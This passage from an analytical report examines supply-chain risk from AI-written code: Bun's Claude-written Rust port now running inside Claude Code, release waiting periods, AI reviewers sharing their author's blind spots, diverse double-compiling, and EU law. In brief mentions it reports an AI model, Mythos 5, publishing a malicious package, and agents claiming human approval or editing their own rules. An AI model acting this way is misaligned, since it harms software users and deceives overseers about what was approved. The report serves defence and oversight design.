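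Claude Code runs on Bun. It switched to the Rust version on 17 June, five weeks after the merge and nine weeks before the stable release that Bun (2026) announced on 20 August. Willison checked the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the number of an unreleased Bun version. One of the most widely used coding tools therefore runs on a program written by Claude and reviewed mostly by Claude, and people use that tool to write software for others. This resembles Thompson's compiler, except that Bun's source is public and any flaws are probably visible in it. Other companies, including Vercel and DigitalOcean, support Bun on their hosting services.

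Human attention has since become scarcer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that Bun's bot had 1,277 open pull requests on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) counted over 5,000 open pull requests from all sources shortly before the August release. In the preceding month, the bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790.

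### Builds, releases and the wait before users update

Signatures and certificates of origin confirm who published a release and where it was built. They can expose a file that somebody swapped after the build, but not a flaw that was already in the source code. The xz release and the infected AsyncAPI packages both carried genuine signatures or certificates.

Some firms are also changing the order of these checks. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges over 30,000 changes a day and now runs automated tests after the merge instead of before. This can be just as safe if every change is tested before it goes live, but it means a change can be approved and merged before it has been tested.

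The next barrier is waiting before installing a new version, because many attackers rely on projects to install a bad one within hours of its release, before anyone notices. Since 12 November 2026, Cargo, the tool that installs Rust packages, has let developers refuse versions newer than a limit they set, such as three days. TecAdmin's *Rust 1.100 Released* (2026) notes that the feature is off by default, that one common installation command ignores it, and that the Rust team doesn't consider it a complete defence.

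A three-day wait would have stopped the quick attacks and none of the patient ones:

| Case | Time before removal or discovery | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package | About an hour | Yes |
| Unauthorised Cline release | About 8 hours | Yes |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Yes |
| xz backdoor | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds backdoor | About eight months | No |

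Waiting works only if the new version is examined in the meantime. Automated scanners do this for public packages, which is how PyPI caught the package from Mythos 5. Scanners are much less likely to detect a missing permission check within three days, or at all. The wait also delays repairs, so Cargo lets developers override it for an urgent security fix.

Slow release cycles give more protection, and are part of the reason the xz backdoor did so little harm. A critical infrastructure operator that updates its software once a year would avoid most short-lived attacks, but would also run for months with flaws that attackers already know about.

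### Two routes into infrastructure

AI-written code can reach an operator through a shared dependency, even if the operator bans coding assistants. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, is the clearest example. Its developers added about 19,700 commits in the two weeks before 1 November 2026, the most ever. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, attributed the record to AI-assisted patches and to developers expecting a version with long-term support.

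One of those patches might start when a developer's AI assistant finds a bug and drafts a fix. A maintainer reviews it and passes it on to Torvalds. Volunteers and companies test the result for about seven weeks before the stable release, and a distributor then packages it for customers such as hospitals and power companies. Those customers never decide to use AI, and they can't tell from the update which lines a model wrote. Torvalds said that humans often have to rewrite AI-suggested patches before they are usable, so the kernel's human review appears to be working. Nobody has published how many of the 19,700 commits involved AI.

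Smaller dependencies have fewer people to review changes. Only about 5% of commits to critical packages carried an AI marker in July, but AI World notes that many important codebases have only one or two maintainers. A volunteer may be the only person who reviews an agent's change before it reaches thousands of companies.

The second route is through the operator's own programmers, or a supplier's. AUMOVIO, which makes electronics for cars, uses a coding assistant on active projects in C and C++, according to *Generation and Verification* (2026). The assistant writes code and checks it against the company's rules. In a trial, developers used the checking function most, often on code they had written themselves, and they didn't fully trust what the assistant wrote. This is good evidence that AI assistance has reached a safety-critical industry, but not that AI-written code is running in the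 brakes or steering of cars on the road, because such code still has to pass review and certification. Bashi's credit software is an example from finance.

Comparable public evidence is missing for power, railways, aviation and medical devices. Its absence is only weak evidence about what is happening in those sectors, because their companies keep their code private and have no general duty to say how they wrote it.

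These industries have strict software rules, which apply to AI-written code as they do to any other. The North American grid security standard, CIP-010, requires operators of important grid systems to record what software they run and authorise changes to it. For larger systems, they must also verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. Makers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard, tracing code to written requirements and testing it more thoroughly the more lives depend on it.

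Operators' change controls are probably good at stopping accidents and unauthorised changes. A backdoor in a supplier's genuine update is harder to stop, because the update comes from the right source, arrives intact and does what the operator bought it for. SolarWinds' update met all three conditions and still compromised nine US federal agencies. The operator's best protection against such an update is to limit what the software can reach, for instance by keeping the machines that control a power station off the internet. Nobody has published a measurement of how often change control stops a bad update, so any estimate of this last barrier's strength is largely a judgement.

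### Checks that fail for different reasons

Ghanem lists six things that an AI author and its checker can share, any of which can lead them to miss the same flaws:

- training data
- the model they descend from
- the vendor and its training methods
- tools, prompts and other context
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

Switching to a reviewer from another vendor changes the third and part of the second. The training data will still overlap heavily, as the correlated errors between different companies' models suggest. The reviewers in the Bun port shared even more with the author, because they were also Claude and differed only in what they had been told and shown. That difference probably helped, since a reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning can't be persuaded by it, but the reviewers still shared any habits that come from training.

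Compilers, fuzzers and mathematical proofs change the fifth item, so they add more independence than another model would, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover. The sixth item is the hardest to change, because no checker can enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. Ghanem therefore lets only people decide what the software should do.

Reproducible builds are an independent check on the build system. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several parties can then build a release separately and compare the results. If one build server has added something, its file won't match. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their backdoor during the build, so a separate build could have exposed it.

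Comparing builds doesn't solve Thompson's problem, because a compromised compiler would add the same backdoor for everyone. David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler. It can be slow or crude, as long as it doesn't contain the same backdoor. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, and the test goes as follows:

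1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program differs from the suspect one bit by bit, since another compiler made it, but it should behave as the source says.
2. Use that new program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration and its builds are reproducible, the two files will be identical. An alteration like Thompson's would show up as a difference, because the second compiler would not have inserted it. Wheeler showed that this works on real compilers, including the widely used GCC. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

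Language models have no equivalent test. Nobody outside the developer has the data and computing power to train the same model again, and a second training run would probably not produce identical parameters. Wheeler's method can confirm that a compiler faithfully translated the code a model wrote, but it can't show why the model wrote that code. The idea behind the method still applies, though. A second tool doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it is unlikely to share the first one's fault.

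Records of which model wrote what would also help firms find flawed code. If an AI developer discovered that one version of its model often left out permission checks, a firm with good records could list all the code from that version and examine it first, rather than having to search everything. At present, most such records are commit signatures, which are too incomplete for this.

Manji's experience suggests how to make the records reliable. Agents should have their own accounts, so that their actions don't appear under a person's name. Approvals should count only if they come from accounts that no agent can use, because an agent's note that a person agreed is only the agent's own claim. Agents also shouldn't be able to change the rules they work under. Bashi shows that written instructions achieve little on their own. Only three of the 45 standing corrections to its agents were fully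 backed by a technical mechanism. Two existing frameworks cover part of this. A draft of SLSA would require two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch, and in-toto records who performed each step on the way to a release.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its original timetable, the first duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

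The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- provide security updates, normally for at least five years
- take care when they choose outside components, including open-source ones
- keep a list of the software components in each product, covering at least the direct dependencies

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are exempt, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties. Cars, certified aircraft equipment and medical devices fall under separate rules. Much of what operators do themselves also falls under separate rules, because software that a power company writes for its own use is not a product on the market.

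The act makes a manufacturer responsible for its product whoever or whatever wrote the code, so the manufacturer has a reason to check an agent's work. But the act doesn't require a record of AI authorship. The insurer could use the list of components, which includes packages and versions, to find a program that contains xz, but the list wouldn't show that a model wrote the upload form, or which model. No general law in the EU or the United States appears to require that information for ordinary commercial software. SOC 2, a voluntary standard, doesn't require it either, and Manji notes that it doesn't even prescribe review by a second person.
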